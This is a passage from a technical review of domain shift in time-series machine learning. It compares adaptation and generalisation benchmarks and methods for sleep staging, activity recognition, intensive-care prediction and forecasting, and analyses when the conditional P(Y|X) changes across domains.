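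The same argument supports no conclusion for CAP, where the pooled model was wrong on a quarter of the recordings. The people recorded also differed between machines. The five on Machine C had an average age of 73, while the averages for the other four machines were between 26 and 37. They were awake in 28% of their recordings, compared with 7% to 12% on the other machines. Holding out Machine C cut accuracy from 63.4% to 40.1%, while holding out one of the others cut it from 78.1% to 68.5% on average. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues had converted all recordings to 100 readings per second and normalised each channel, which rules out the sampling rate as a cause and makes a simple difference in gain unlikely. But the drop still reflects changes in machine, age and class frequency together, so we cannot tell how much of it the machine caused.

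SEDFx has an even larger difference in class frequencies. The oldest group was awake in 48% of its recordings and the youngest in 16%, yet this task had the smallest loss of the five. One possible reason is that training balanced the classes, so the model could not apply the training domains' class frequencies to the new group.

The benchmark also compared ERM with eight methods designed for new domains. IRM, which looks for stable features, averaged 62.6% on the five tasks, while ERM averaged 66.4%. Only one method beat ERM on average, a variant that penalises the variance of features within a domain, at 67.6%. Each method was given 20 random hyperparameter settings, and the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains was chosen. The whole search ran three times. IRM still trailed ERM when labels from the test domain guided the choice (63.2% against 68.3%),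 so a bad choice of settings does not explain its deficit. The result doesn't show that stable features are absent, because with two to four training domains, many unstable features look stable.

### A pattern that reverses

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also built a dataset, Spurious-Fourier, where they knew what changed between domains. Each half-second signal mixes a slow wave (2 or 4 cycles per second) with a fast one (7 or 9), and each wave indicates one of two classes. The fast wave indicates the correct class 75% of the time in every domain. The slow wave is correct 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

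If the two waves are independent once the class is known, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a window belongs to class A:

| Slow wave votes | Fast wave votes | Training domain, 90% | Training domain, 80% | Test domain, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| A | B | 75% | 57% | 4% |
| B | A | 25% | 43% | 96% |
| B | B | 4% | 8% | 75% |

All four kinds of window are common in every domain, so the domains overlap completely, but P(Y|X) differs between them. The probability of the class given the fast wave alone is still 75% in every domain, so a model that ignored the slow wave would be right 75% of the time in any of them.

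ERM relied on the slow wave, which predicts the label correctly in 85% of the training windows, and classified only 9.8% of the test windows correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the test domain was added to training, the slow wave was correct in only 60% of windows overall, and ERM switched to the fast wave and reached 74.5% accuracy.

The other methods' results depended on how the final model was chosen. A model that uses only the fast wave scores 75% on spare data from the training domains, and one that uses the slow wave scores 85%, so picking the setting with the best training-domain score discards the model that would have worked. Under this rule, all nine methods scored between 9.2% and 10.4%. When labels from the test domain guided the choice instead, IRM reached 58.8% and VREx reached 63.7%, while ERM reached 12.1%. IRM and VREx had therefore produced better models among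 their 20 settings, but finding them required labels that a real user wouldn't have. Both methods did worse than ERM on the five real tasks, which suggests that the shifts in those tasks are not mainly reversals of this kind.

### From one person to another

In WOODS, models train on several domains and have no data from the target. *ADATIME* (Ragab, Eldele and colleagues, 2022) studies unsupervised domain adaptation from a single source, and its problem statement includes the equation P_S(y|x) = P_T(y|x). It compares eleven adaptation methods on five datasets, with ten source–target pairs in each and the same small convolutional network throughout. Each domain is a person in four of the datasets and an operating condition of a machine with bearing faults in the fifth, MFD.

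The scores are macro-F1, the F-score averaged over classes, so rare activities count as much as common ones. The last two columns show averages over all eleven methods.

| Dataset | Trained on target labels | Trained on source only | Gap | Adapted, settings chosen with source labels | Adapted, settings chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity (UCIHAR) | 100.0 | 65.9 | 34.1 | 85.2 | 87.9 |
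| Activity (WISDM) | 98.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.0 |
| Activity (HHAR) | 98.6 | 63.1 | 35.5 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Sleep stage (SSC) | 72.1 | 51.7 | 20.4 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| Bearing faults (MFD) | 99.4 | 72.5 | 26.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 |

The gaps here are the differences between the two scores. AdaTime reports gaps that differ from these by up to about three points for UCIHAR, HHAR and SSC.

The loss on HHAR is 9 points in WOODS and 35 in AdaTime. WOODS trained on four devices and tested on the fifth, while AdaTime trained on one person and tested on another, with the same model of smartphone for everyone. The metrics and reference models also differ, so the two losses are not directly comparable.

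In four of the five datasets, a model trained on the target person or machine was almost perfect, so the window nearly determines the label within a domain. As the gain example showed, this doesn't prove that the domains share a rule. The adapted models provide better evidence. On UCIHAR, the best method, DIRT-T, reached 93.7 on the target person after training on labels from someone else. It was also trained to classify the source windows correctly, so these people's labels can't conflict much on windows they share.

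On WISDM, the best method reached only 62.4 out of a possible 98. WISDM's participants differ most in how often they did each activity, and matching features across domains with different class frequencies causes errors even when nothing else has changed. This could explain the low score, but the benchmark has no run with equalised frequencies to isolate this cause. Methods that try to match each class separately, such as DIRT-T, also tended to do better than those that match only the overall features.

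Ragab and colleagues also replaced the convolutional network with an LSTM on UCIHAR. All ten methods they tried scored lower with the LSTM, and the best score fell from 93.7 to 66.2. They report no results for an LSTM trained on target labels, so the drop could reflect the LSTM's poor fit to activity data in general as easily as a special sensitivity to shift.

### Choosing a model without target labels

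Most adaptation methods have several settings, such as the weight on the alignment loss, and results depend heavily on them. By AdaTime's own table, six of the eleven original papers chose their settings with labelled target data, which the problem supposedly lacks. AdaTime tried 100 combinations for each method and dataset and compared four ways of choosing among them:

- the error on spare source data
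- deep embedded validation (DEV), a reweighted source error
- the error on five labelled target examples per class
- the error on a large labelled target set, which serves as an upper limit

DEV is importance weighting applied to the features instead of the windows. A small classifier learns to separate source features from target features, and its output gives a weight w for each spare source example. With ℓ for the model's loss on that example, the estimate of the target error is

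$$\overline{w\ell}+\eta\,(\overline{w}-1),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)},$$

where a bar denotes an average. The weights should average 1, so the second term is zero in expectation, and it reduces the noise in the first. The estimate is right only if the probability of each label given the features is the same in both domains.

Of the two label-free criteria, DEV scored higher than plain source error on WISDM (54.5 against 53.3) and MFD (81.0 against 77.8), but lower on the other three datasets. On MFD, one method (DSAN) scored 81.7 with settings chosen using target labels and 52.6 with settings chosen by source error. A model trained on the source with no adaptation scored 72.5, so a user who had no target labels and relied on source error would have lost about 20 points by adapting with DSAN. With five labelled examples per class, scores came within two points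 of the upper limit on three datasets, but fell about four points short on MFD and five on WISDM.

Choosing models by source error worked tolerably on average in AdaTime and failed completely on Spurious-Fourier. It works when models that do better on the source also tend to do better on the target, and checking this requires target labels.

### Intensive care, and a target that is harder for everyone

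Medical records are useful because the outcome doesn't depend on how someone interprets the signal. In *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series*, Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang (2022) predicted whether a patient would die during a stay in intensive care from 41 measurements recorded hourly for up to 48 hours. Their method, CLUDA, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same series. It adds adversarial alignment and a term that pulls each target series towards its nearest source series.

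One experiment split the patients of a Boston hospital into four age groups, giving twelve source–target pairs. The metric was AUROC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A model without adaptation averaged 0.750 and CLUDA averaged 0.773. CLUDA was best in nine of the twelve pairs. Of the ten other adaptation methods, six averaged below the model without adaptation, and the best reached 0.756. All settings were chosen without labelled target data.

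A second experiment moved models between the Boston hospital and one in Amsterdam. Without adaptation the AUROC for mortality was as follows.

| | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 0.831 | 0.709 |
| Trained in Amsterdam | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The Boston model loses 0.122 when it moves to Amsterdam (first row), but a model trained on Amsterdam's own patients scores only 0.012 higher there (second column), so most of the drop remains even with local training. Either death is harder to predict from these measurements in Amsterdam, or the Amsterdam model suffers from having fewer patients to learn from (about 13,800 against 34,300). The Amsterdam model scores higher in Boston (0.774) than in Amsterdam (0.721). With adaptation, CLUDA trained on Boston labels reached 0.739 in Amsterdam, which is better than the local model.

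A change in accuracy from source to target is poor evidence about whether P(Y|X) has changed. It is better to compare the source model's accuracy on target data with that of a model trained in the target, if there is enough labelled target data to train a good one.

### A simulator where the cause is known

In real recordings the cause of a shift is a guess. To control it, Hoyez, Mirbach and colleagues, in *Which Time Series Domain Shifts can Neural Networks Adapt to?*, simulated a chemical reaction. Two input concentrations vary as noisy sine waves, and a system of equations turns them into two output concentrations. The classifier has to decide which of three temperature ranges the reaction took place in. Temperature T and flow velocity v affect the outputs through the strength of the reaction, k:

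$$\ln k=\alpha_1(1-\beta)(T-T_{\max})-\alpha_2\,\beta\,v .$$

The parameter β sets how much the reaction depends on velocity instead of temperature.

A "content shift" in their terms changes the input waves and leaves the system alone. A "style shift" changes the system, for example its coefficients or the delay before it reacts. The distinction matches the one between covariate and concept shift closely. Write u for the inputs and z for the outputs, and suppose the classifier receives both. Temperature is set independently of the input waves, so

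$$P(T\mid u,z)\propto P(T)\,P(z\mid u,T),$$

and the distribution of u does not appear on the right. A pure content shift therefore leaves the conditional equal. Changing β does not. Leaving out the velocity term, raising β from 0.5 to 0.8 means that the same reaction strength comes from a temperature 2.5 times as far below the maximum.

Hoyez and colleagues trained four adaptation methods and a plain convolutional classifier on one source system, then made the target increasingly different from it in steps. They trained each method ten times at each step.

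- When β changed, all four methods lost accuracy more gradually than the plain classifier. RAINCOAT, which combines time and frequency features, was best at most values of β.
- When the delay changed, RAINCOAT was again best. Accuracy recovered beyond a delay of 14 steps, because the inputs are periodic and a long enough delay brings the waves back into line.
- When noise increased, AdvSKM was best. This method aligns frequency-based features with a version of MMD. Hoyez and colleagues suggest that white noise, which is present at every frequency, disturbs RAINCOAT's frequency features.
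- The two contrastive methods, CLUDA and CoTMix, did less well overall than the two that use frequencies.

Adaptation worked despite a moderate change in P(Y|X), which can happen when the change is orderly. Here a single parameter moves all three temperature classes together. Noise in the inputs passes through the reaction, so it is a content shift with an equal conditional, while noise added to the outputs changes the conditional. AdvSKM did best under both, so the ranking of methods followed the type of disturbance rather than whether the assumption held. Hoyez and colleagues also define shifts in the amplitude, mean and frequency of the input waves, which would be the clearest cases of covariate shift, but report no results for them. All their inputs are periodic, which probably favours methods that use frequencies.

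### Unknown classes and pretrained models

The benchmarks so far give both domains the same classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) removes one class from each domain in two activity datasets and one sleep dataset. The model must then recognise the shared classes and reject windows from the class it never saw. It is scored with the H-score, 2AB/(A+B), where A is the accuracy on shared classes and B the accuracy on unknown ones, so the score is near zero if either accuracy is.

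The study combined six adaptation methods with four networks. The best H-scores were 64.6 and 61.2 on the activity datasets and 57.6 on sleep, all from a network that joins a Fourier layer to a convolutional one. A plain convolutional network scored slightly lower. TSLANet and S3, two newer architectures that do well in ordinary classification, mostly did worse than either. Scores also depended on which people were the source and target. With the same method, network and dataset, the score was 81.5 for one pair of people and 39.2 for another.

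In September 2026 Mussard and colleagues repeated the exercise for the case where the trained model is available but the source data no longer are. They added three foundation models (MOMENT, Mantis and Chronos), which are networks pretrained on large collections of time series. They froze each one and put a small trainable layer on top.

Pretraining did not help consistently. The best method of the earlier benchmark, which uses source data, served as a reference. With Mantis, it scored 82.5 on the first activity dataset, compared with 64.6 for the best small network. But it scored lower than the best small network on the second activity dataset (59.3 against 61.2) and on sleep (42.4 against 55.6). Without source data, the small networks usually matched or beat all three foundation models on the second activity dataset and on sleep. MOMENT's very low scores on the first activity dataset came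 from poor accuracy on the source itself, before any shift.

The comparison also depended on how the rejection threshold was set. Most of these methods reject a window as unknown when the model's highest class probability is below a fixed threshold. On images, a wide range of thresholds gives about the same score, but on time series the useful range was narrow, and the best threshold varied from one pair of people to the next. Mussard and colleagues instead set the threshold automatically by splitting the model's confidence scores on unlabelled target windows into two groups. For one method on the first activity dataset, this raised the S3 network from 45.7 to 50.7 and Mantis from 8.5 to 59.6, which moved Mantis from far behind to first place with the same features.

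If a model's probabilities were accurate in the source and P(Y|X) were equal across domains, a given confidence would mean the same thing for every target person. If it means different things for different people, the best threshold would be expected to vary between pairs. Such variation doesn't prove that P(Y|X) differs, because neural networks are often badly calibrated even on source data, and the best threshold also depends on how many windows are unknown and how hard they are to tell apart. Both benchmarks tuned their settings on labelled target data from separate pairs, so a user without such pairs should expect lower scores.

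In November 2026 Abeywickrama and colleagues found that classifiers built on frozen foundation models also lose accuracy when a machine's operating condition changes. When they divided one frozen network's feature space into regions, some regions lost a lot of accuracy and others almost none. A single correction for the whole space improved accuracy on the new condition but reduced it on the old one. They then learned a separate correction for each region, using labels for 5% of the new condition's training data. Average macro-F1 over four bearing conditions stayed above 0.95, although the classifier was not told which condition each window came from. One rule can therefore serve all four conditions, either because their labels agree or because the features reveal the condition, so leaving concept shift out of scope did little harm for bearings.

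### Severe shifts that do no damage

In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (November 2026) tested whether larger input shifts are more dangerous for forecasting. They ran two frozen foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three sets of road-traffic recordings, and created three shifts in each: from weekdays to weekends, from rush hour to quieter hours, and from one group of sensors to another. They measured severity in three ways, mainly by the transport distance between the raw readings.

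The forecasting error stayed level or fell in seven of the nine cases, by as much as 55% in one dataset. The clearest failure was at weekends in the one dataset of vehicle counts rather than speeds. The error there rose by up to 29%, although this shift was measured as the least severe of the three in that dataset.

The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Both models normalise each window and undo the scaling after the forecast, as reversible instance normalisation does. Such a forecaster f satisfies

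$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b\qquad\text{for every } a>0 \text{ and } b .$$

If past and future readings all rise by b, the forecast also rises by b and the error stays the same, but the transport distance between the old and new readings is |b|, which can be arbitrarily large. Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models and found that doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts.

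The weekend failure probably occurs because the next values depend on the day of the week, which the models' input doesn't include. The models received 512 readings at 15-minute intervals, a little over five days, so a forecast for a Saturday morning is based almost entirely on weekdays. A router that uses the timestamp had a mean error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes on weekends, against 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2, which fits this explanation. Adapting the model on unlabelled test data did not fix the failure.

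Distances may still be useful. Bishi and colleagues cite a comparison across datasets in which transport distance and the loss of foundation models had a correlation above 0.60. Distance may rank whole datasets but fail to rank the shifts within one deployment. The algebra also changes for classifiers, because normalising their windows removes any class information in the offset and scale.

### Splitting a loss into two parts

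Since the size of an input shift is a poor guide, it makes sense to ask how much of a measured loss the inputs account for. Write ℓ_S(x) for the model's average loss on window x when the label follows the source conditional, and ℓ_T(x) when it follows the target's. The change in error then splits exactly:

$$R_T-R_S=\int\big(p_T(x)-p_S(x)\big)\,\ell_S(x)\,dx+\int p_T(x)\,\big(\ell_T(x)-\ell_S(x)\big)\,dx .$$

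The first integral is the input part, which is positive when the target has more of the windows on which the model already did poorly. The second is the conditional part, which is zero if P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. Reweighting the source errors by the density ratio estimates the error the model would have on target inputs with source labels. Subtracting the plain source error from this estimate gives the input part, and subtracting the estimate from the target error gives the conditional part. The calculation needs target labels, so it can only diagnose a loss of accuracy after the fact.

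In the marathon runner example, the error of a detector with a single cut-off rose from 5% to 45%. All 40 percentage points belong to the input part, because the rule linking movement strength to activity never changed. In the rhythmic windows example, the source rule is wrong on 20% of windows of either kind. If the target wearer's walking has become less rhythmic, the error rises to 44%, and all 24 additional points belong to the conditional part.

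The split depends on the order of the two steps. One can instead reweight the target errors to match the source inputs and compare the conditionals there. In the last example, this gives a conditional part of 22 points and an input part of 2, close to the result from the first order. The difference is large in the version where the wearer just walks less. The rule's total error stays at 20% there, and the first order gives zero for both parts, while the second gives a conditional part of +16 points and an input part of −16. P(Y|X) did change in that case, from 80% to 31% for rhythmic windows, but in the first order the errors this added for one kind of window cancelled those it removed for the other. A conditional part of zero therefore does not prove that the conditionals are equal.

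Limited overlap between the domains is a more serious problem. ℓ_S(x) is undefined for a window that the source never produces, and for long windows the density ratio becomes unusable well before overlap disappears. One can restrict the split to windows that both domains produce and report the rest separately, but for long sequences the rest may be nearly all the windows. Computing the split on learned features avoids this, but covariate shift in the windows can then appear as concept shift in the features.

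The method suits tables of data better because they have far fewer inputs than a window, but the results so far are not conclusive. Reddy and colleagues' estimates of concept shift in eight tables were too large to be right, so they can't be used to work out how much of the eight points of accuracy that XGBoost lost in new domains came from concept shift.

For time series, Fries and colleagues used such a split, with the second order, to estimate the gap in P(Y|X) for carbon and water exchange, which is a regression problem. For time-series classifiers, WOODS, AdaTime, CLUDA's experiments and the two universal-adaptation benchmarks report no such split, although all of them have the target labels it requires.

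## Weaker assumptions and when they let a model generalise

Several proposed assumptions let P(Y|X) differ between domains but keep something else fixed, such as the causal links between variables, the shape of a signal's spectrum, or the conditional distribution given some extra observations. Under a weaker assumption, the model can carry over less from the source, so it needs another way to learn what is specific to the target.

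### Keeping the causal links

Li and colleagues, whose compounding argument failed because both of their runs obeyed the same rule, first consider a small change to the covariate shift assumption. Write z_{t+1} for the next value of a series and pa(z_{t+1}) for its parents, the past values that influence it directly. "Parent shift" assumes

$$P_S(z_{t+1}\mid pa(z_{t+1}))=P_T(z_{t+1}\mid pa(z_{t+1})),\qquad P_S(pa(z_{t+1}))\neq P_T(pa(z_{t+1})).$$

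For a forecaster that receives all the parents, parent shift is just covariate shift. If some parents are hidden, as when the forecaster receives v but not u, the parent shift assumption can hold without helping, because the model can't condition on the hidden ones.

Their own proposal, causal conditional shift, gives up the equality and keeps the links:

$$P_S(z_{t+1}\mid pa(z_{t+1}))\neq P_T(z_{t+1}\mid pa(z_{t+1})),\qquad A_S=A_T .$$

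A is the causal structure. It has one entry for each ordered pair of variables and each time lag up to some maximum, which records whether the first variable influences the second after that delay. Influence here is Granger causality, meaning that the past of one series helps to predict another.

A structure of this kind doesn't include the size or sign of each effect. If v follows v_t = 3v_{t−1} + b·u³_{t−1}, then a domain with b = 2 and a domain with b = −2 have the same structure, but raising u raises v in the first and lowers it in the second. The model therefore needs labelled target data, and Li and colleagues give every method in their experiments 5% of it. Knowing the structure reduces the number of strengths the model has to estimate from those data. Nine channels and five lags allow 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 possible links, but if the source data show that only 30 exist, the model has to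 estimate only 30 strengths. In forecasting, the labels are easy to get because they are just later readings. For an activity classifier, someone would have to watch the wearer again to label the data.

They admit that the assumption also fails in their medical example, because a different insulin delay changes the structure. With readings every ten minutes, delays of 10 and 20 minutes put the link at lag 1 in one structure and at lag 2 in the other, so A_S and A_T differ in two entries. They therefore relax the assumption to allow slightly different structures, and penalise the average absolute difference between the source and target structures. The penalty only pulls the target structure towards the source structure, so a wrong structure learned from scarce target data can't corrupt the source's.

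The Granger Causality Alignment model infers the links for lag 1, then lag 2 given lag 1, and so on. A further penalty favours few links. The model then forecasts from the linked values alone. Both domains share one network, but each has its own learned vector for adjusting the links and another for adjusting their strengths.

Li and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the target error by the training errors in both domains, penalties for limited data, and 3K times the difference between the structures, minus the lowest achievable source error. Aligning the structures can tighten this bound, but the bound can't show that the source helps. The second-to-last line of the proof has the target error on both sides of the inequality, and the other terms on the right never add up to less than zero. The resulting bound is therefore never tighter than the ordinary one for training on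 the few target labels alone. The proof also assumes that source and target forecasts differ by at most K times the difference between the structures. Two domains with identical structures would then have identical forecasts, which contradicts the premise that strengths vary.

The experiments are better evidence. Compared with the natural baseline, an LSTM trained on the source data and the same 5% of target data, Granger Causality Alignment had an average error 7% lower on simulated series, 15% lower for air quality in different cities, 39% lower for human motion, and 60% lower for heart rate during different activities. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from transferring the structure. Removing the penalty on structural differences reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the sparse forecaster itself.

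Cai and colleagues later found a similar result when forecasting human motion without any target labels. Granger Causality Alignment had a mean squared error of 0.217, averaged over twelve pairs of domains. TimeMixer, a newer forecaster that separates trends from seasonal patterns, reached 0.085 with plain adversarial alignment added, so the choice of network mattered more than the assumption about domains.

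### Moving the links to hidden variables

Direct links between measured quantities often don't exist. Pixels in a video of someone walking don't cause one another, because the movement of the joints produces them all. Cai and colleagues therefore place the causal structure among a few latent (unmeasured) variables z:

$$x_t=g(z_t),\qquad z_{t,i}=f_i\big(pa(z_{t,i}),\,u,\,\varepsilon_{t,i}\big),\qquad Y=C(z_1,\dots,z_T).$$

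Here u is the domain, ε is noise, g turns the latent state into a reading, and C assigns the class. The domain may change how the latent state evolves, but the links between latent variables stay the same.

The last equation extends the idea to classification, and it has a consequence that is easy to miss. The function g is invertible and neither g nor C depends on the domain. The window therefore determines the latent states, the latent states determine the class, and they do so by the same rule everywhere:

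$$Y=C\big(g^{-1}(x_1),\dots,g^{-1}(x_T)\big).$$

For a classifier, this "causal conditional shift" implies that P(Y|X) is equal across domains. The only conditional that may change is that of the next latent state given the past, which is part of P(X). The model also does not cover the gain example, because a gain that differs between watches changes g and cannot be detected from a single reading.

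Cai and colleagues also prove that data can identify the latent variables, up to their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each one. The proof requires the past to affect the distribution of each latent variable in sufficiently varied ways, which they state as a condition on second and third derivatives of the log-probability. This condition is demanding because it fails whenever the next latent value is a function of the past plus normal noise of constant variance, which makes the third derivatives all zero. Cai and colleagues name the need for sufficient change as the main limitation.

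The method, Latent Causality Alignment, reconstructs the window from the latent variables and penalises both dense links and links that appear in only one domain. It uses no target labels. On ten pairs of people from the UCIHAR activity data it had an average F-score of 0.950, against 0.892 for the best of nine other adaptation methods, and on ten pairs from HHAR it scored 0.917 against 0.858. On video clips of human actions the margin was smaller, at 94.3% accuracy against 93.4% for the best earlier method. These are strong results for a classifier that still relies on equal conditionals. They fit the earlier evidence that people in these activity datasets rarely produce the same window under different labels.

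### Adjusting amplitudes only among similar spectra

Alignment can pair the wrong windows across domains. Li, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration*, respond by limiting which windows a method may treat as comparable. They work with the spectrum H(f) of a window's learned features, meaning the strength and timing of its oscillation at each frequency f, and assume that

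$$H_d(f)\approx g_d(f)\,Z(f).$$

Z is a pattern that is fairly stable across domains, and g_d is a domain-specific factor that amplifies some frequencies and weakens others. This is presented as an empirical approximation, not a strict model of how the data arise.

The method has two stages and uses no target data:

1. Train a preliminary network by ERM on the source datasets, compute the power spectrum of each window's features, and sort the windows into K clusters of similar spectra. Store one reference amplitude r_k(f) per cluster, frequency and feature channel, then discard the network.
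2. Train the final network from scratch. For each window, find the cluster k whose reference is nearest to the window's own spectrum, and replace the features' amplitudes with the reference:

$$\tilde H(f)=\frac{r_k(f)}{|H(f)|}\,H(f).$$

The adjusted features keep the timing of each oscillation and the identity of the cluster, but lose nearly all other information about amplitude. If g_d only rescales frequencies, the adjustment removes its effect. It also removes any class information that amplitudes carry within a cluster, so putting all windows in a single cluster is risky. Strong slow waves distinguish deep sleep, and a single reference would give every window the same slow-wave strength.

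The choice of cluster is the weak step. The method compares the window's uncorrected spectrum with the references, so g_d also affects the comparison. If an electrode dampens slow waves, the method could assign a deep-sleep window to the wrong cluster and then calibrate it to the wrong amplitudes.

For sleep staging, Li, Mei and colleagues held out each of five source datasets in turn, then tested on six other datasets not used to train any model. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, averaged over datasets.

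| Method | Held-out source dataset | Six further datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| Feature matching by MMD | 62.8 | 71.2 |
| Feature matching by covariances (CORAL) | 59.6 | 71.3 |
| Calibration, one reference for all windows | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| Calibration, one reference per dataset | 63.1 | 73.9 |
| Structure-stratified calibration | 69.4 | 75.1 |

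The full method beat ERM on all six further datasets, by between 2.7 and 7.4 points. Feature matching gained about one point on average and IRM lost several. The two ablations in the table show that clustering explains only part of the full method's gain. On held-out source datasets, a single reference gives 6.6 of the 9.6 points gained over ERM. On the further datasets, most of the gain comes from using several references. There, one reference per dataset does nearly as well as one per cluster, and did better on two of the six.

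Scores were weak with one cluster, improved markedly with two, and levelled off at three. This is consistent with the method needing only to keep very different spectra apart.

The same approach raised macro-F1 from 73.2 to 81.3 for heart-rhythm disorders, averaged over four datasets, and from 82.8 to 94.4 for activity recognition. However, it brought almost no gain on one heart dataset, and IRM and both kinds of feature matching did better on one activity dataset. IRM averaged 91.8 on activity recognition, nine points above ERM, but it trailed ERM on sleep in these experiments and on the real tasks in WOODS, so its value evidently depends on the datasets.

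Structure-stratified calibration still depends only on the window. If the same window has different labels in two domains, the calibrated prediction must be wrong in at least one of them.

### A reference signal

A classifier can treat identical windows differently only if it receives something besides the window. Call that extra input the context C, for example other unlabelled readings from the same watch. The new assumption is

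$$P_S(Y\mid X,C)=P_T(Y\mid X,C),$$

which may hold when P(Y|X) differs.

The gain example shows how much context is needed. A long window at level 2 comes from the second class if the gain is 1 and from the first if it is 2. Suppose that the watch also records a known signal of size 1, such as a short buzz from its own motor. Each of these n readings equals the gain plus noise of variance 1. If both gains are equally common and the readings average r̄, then

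$$\ln\frac{P(g=2\mid \bar r)}{P(g=1\mid \bar r)}=n(\bar r-1.5).$$

If eight readings average exactly 2, the log-odds are 4, so the probability that the gain is 2 is about 0.98. But the average varies with a standard deviation of 0.35, so picking the more likely gain is right 92% of the time. Being right 98% of the time takes 17 readings.

Half of all long windows are at level 2 when the two gains and the two classes are equally common. Without the reference, a classifier can only guess on these, so its accuracy is 75%. Eight reference readings raise that to 96%. Strictly, a level-2 window with the same r̄ would still have a different label on each watch, but the two watches rarely produce the same r̄.

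A watch with a gain of 3, which never occurred in training, has reference readings that average about 3. A model that allows only for the two training gains infers a gain of 2 with near certainty (log-odds of 12) and applies the cut-off for that gain, which is 3. This watch's classes are at levels 3 and 6, so the first class is centred on the cut-off and the model misclassifies half of it, however long the window. A model that had learned to place the cut-off at 1.5 times the reference average would make almost no errors. Both rules fit training data from two gains equally well, so applying either one to a third gain is an extrapolation.

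### When context can help

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, work out when a set of unlabelled inputs from the same domain improves on the input alone. Write E for the domain and I for mutual information, as in the earlier discussion of hidden confounding. Context helps if I(Y;C|X) is positive. They prove that this requires both

$$I(E;C\mid X)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;E\mid X)>0 .$$

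Context can help a model predict the label only if it reveals something about the domain that the input doesn't, and the label still depends on the domain once the input is known. If the context identifies the domain perfectly, these conditions are also sufficient. Otherwise they aren't, because the context might reveal only the brand of a watch when the label depends on which wrist it is on.

The second condition is concept shift between the training domains. This condition fails under exact covariate shift, so no context can improve on the best classifier. Müller and colleagues note that context can still help a limited model. For example, given the information that a wearer runs a lot, the walking detector with a single cut-off could use a better cut-off, even though the rule linking strength to activity never changes.

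Labelled data from several domains are enough to check both conditions. The first check compares a classifier that receives the domain's name as an extra input with one that does not. The second compares how well a model identifies the domain with and without context. Müller and colleagues ran both checks on two image collections whose domains are styles of picture. In the first collection, a model could identify the domain almost perfectly from a single image, so context did not help. In the second, context made the domain easier to identify, but even the domain's true name did not improve classification. Context-aware models had no advantage on either collection, as the theory predicts.

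For time series, this check is a quick way to find out whether P(Y|X) differs between the training domains. Like the pooled classifier test, it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) in a domain that has no labels.

### In-context risk minimisation

*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to use context directly. Its method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), repeatedly chooses a training domain at random, draws a sequence of examples from it, and trains the model to predict each example's label from its input and the earlier inputs, without their labels. At test time, inputs from a new domain arrive one at a time, and each is added to the context for the next.

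With no context, an ideal ICRM model equals the ideal ERM model, which predicts from P(Y|X) pooled over the training domains. As context from a training domain grows without limit, the model's loss approaches that of a classifier trained for that domain alone. The model then beats ERM exactly when I(Y;E|X) is positive, the same condition that Müller and colleagues give. Under a further assumption about how domain, input and label depend on one another, even one context example helps.

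The third result, on new domains, assumes two normally distributed classes whose means, covariances and class frequencies depend on the domain. Unlabelled data from a new domain can reveal the two clusters but not which class each belongs to. Each domain has a vector that lists its parameters class by class. By the theorem, some algorithm predicts optimally in the new domain if the new domain's vector is closer to some training domain's vector than to any training domain's vector with the two classes swapped.

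For watches with gains 1 and 2 in training, the vectors contain the class levels (1, 2) and (2, 4). A new gain g gives (g, 2g), which for every positive g is closer to one of these than to (2, 1) or (4, 2). So the theorem applies to a gain of 3, given a long context that contains both activities. It doesn't apply to a domain where the first class moved to level 4 while the second stayed at 2, because this gives (4, 2), the swapped version of (2, 4), and the algorithm would reverse every label. The theorem shows only that a suitable algorithm exists, and a network trained on two gains may have learned a different one.

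Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image datasets, with no time series. The table gives average accuracy in percent on new domains.

| Dataset and domains | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 images | ICRM, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, by writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Digits, by angle of rotation | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Tumour slides, by hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
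| Photographs, by type of corruption | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Only the first two rows are clear evidence that a model inferred the domain. On handwriting, 25 unlabelled images from a new writer raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.8% with no context to 69.3%. When Gupta and colleagues trained on contexts that mixed writers, accuracy with 100 images was 80.9%, so the benefit came from images by the same person. A transformer of the same design without context scored 77.4%, which rules out the architecture as the cause.

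On the tumour slides and the corrupted photographs, the model achieved nearly all the gain before it had seen any context, and mixed contexts worked just as well. The training procedure seems to have produced better image features, which are useful but are not evidence that the model identifies the hospital.

Adaptive risk minimisation uses context more simply, condensing it into one summary, and did almost as well on handwriting. It reached 84.6% with 100 images but only 49.5% with no context. On the tumour slides it scored below ERM.

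These experiments draw ICRM's context images at random from the domain, whereas a watch produces windows in order. Twenty-five consecutive two-second windows cover 50 seconds, during which the wearer may do only one activity. If all the windows are at level 2, they are consistent with either gain, and the context adds nothing. A useful context for a sequence model has to reach back far enough to include different activities.

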